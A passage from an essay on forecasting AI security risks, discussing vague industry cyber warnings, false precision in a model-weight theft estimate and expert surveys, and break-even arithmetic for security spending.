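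Company warnings are often too vague to test. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed an open letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the signatories gave organisations only months to prepare. They may well be right, but if the attacks don't come, they could say the preparations worked. FIRST's forecast was badly wrong but more useful, because anyone could compare it with the CVE count and see how wrong it was and when.

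### False precision and the price of security

A sceptic could object that "9% a year" looks like a measurement when it depends on guesses. Changing one guess, each spy's chance of getting the weights out, moved the answer from 1% to 63%. People will probably remember the 9% and forget the guesses, and a company that doesn't want to spend on security could choose guesses that suit it.

Expert surveys have a similar problem. Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts, who on average put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). That interval shows only how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, but readers could easily mistake it for the range of the true risk.

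The usual reply is that anyone deciding how much to spend on security is already relying on a number. Suppose a theft would cost a developer $1 billion, and a security measure costing $20 million a year would halve the chance of one. These figures are illustrative. The measure pays for itself if

0.5 × p × $1,000 million > $20 million

which is true when p is above 4%. A developer that decides against it is behaving as if the risk were below 4%, or as if a theft would cost less than $1 billion, whether or not anybody there has done the calculation. Real organisations make such choices all the time. Hendrix and Faler note that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found, and it must have thought the danger large enough to justify their pay.

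This shows how accurate the risk estimate needs to be for the decision, though it doesn't make the 9% accurate. If the same protection cost $2 million, it would be worth buying at any risk above 0.4%, which includes the whole range from 3% to 32%. If it cost $200 million, the risk would have to exceed 40%, so it wouldn't be worth buying anywhere in that range. The developer needs a better estimate only if the price puts the break-even risk within the range, and it can then decide whether that estimate is worth paying for.

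The cost of a theft may matter more than its probability. If a stolen model could cause $20 billion of damage across society, the $200 million measure would be worthwhile at any risk above 2%. A developer that counts only its own losses would still turn it down, even with a more precise value of p.

The sceptic is right that nobody should publish the 9% alone. A forecaster can publish the range with a list of the guesses behind it, so that people with better information can replace those guesses. For example, an AI developer's security team should know how many employees can reach the weights, and could put that number in place of the 1,000 in the espionage estimate.
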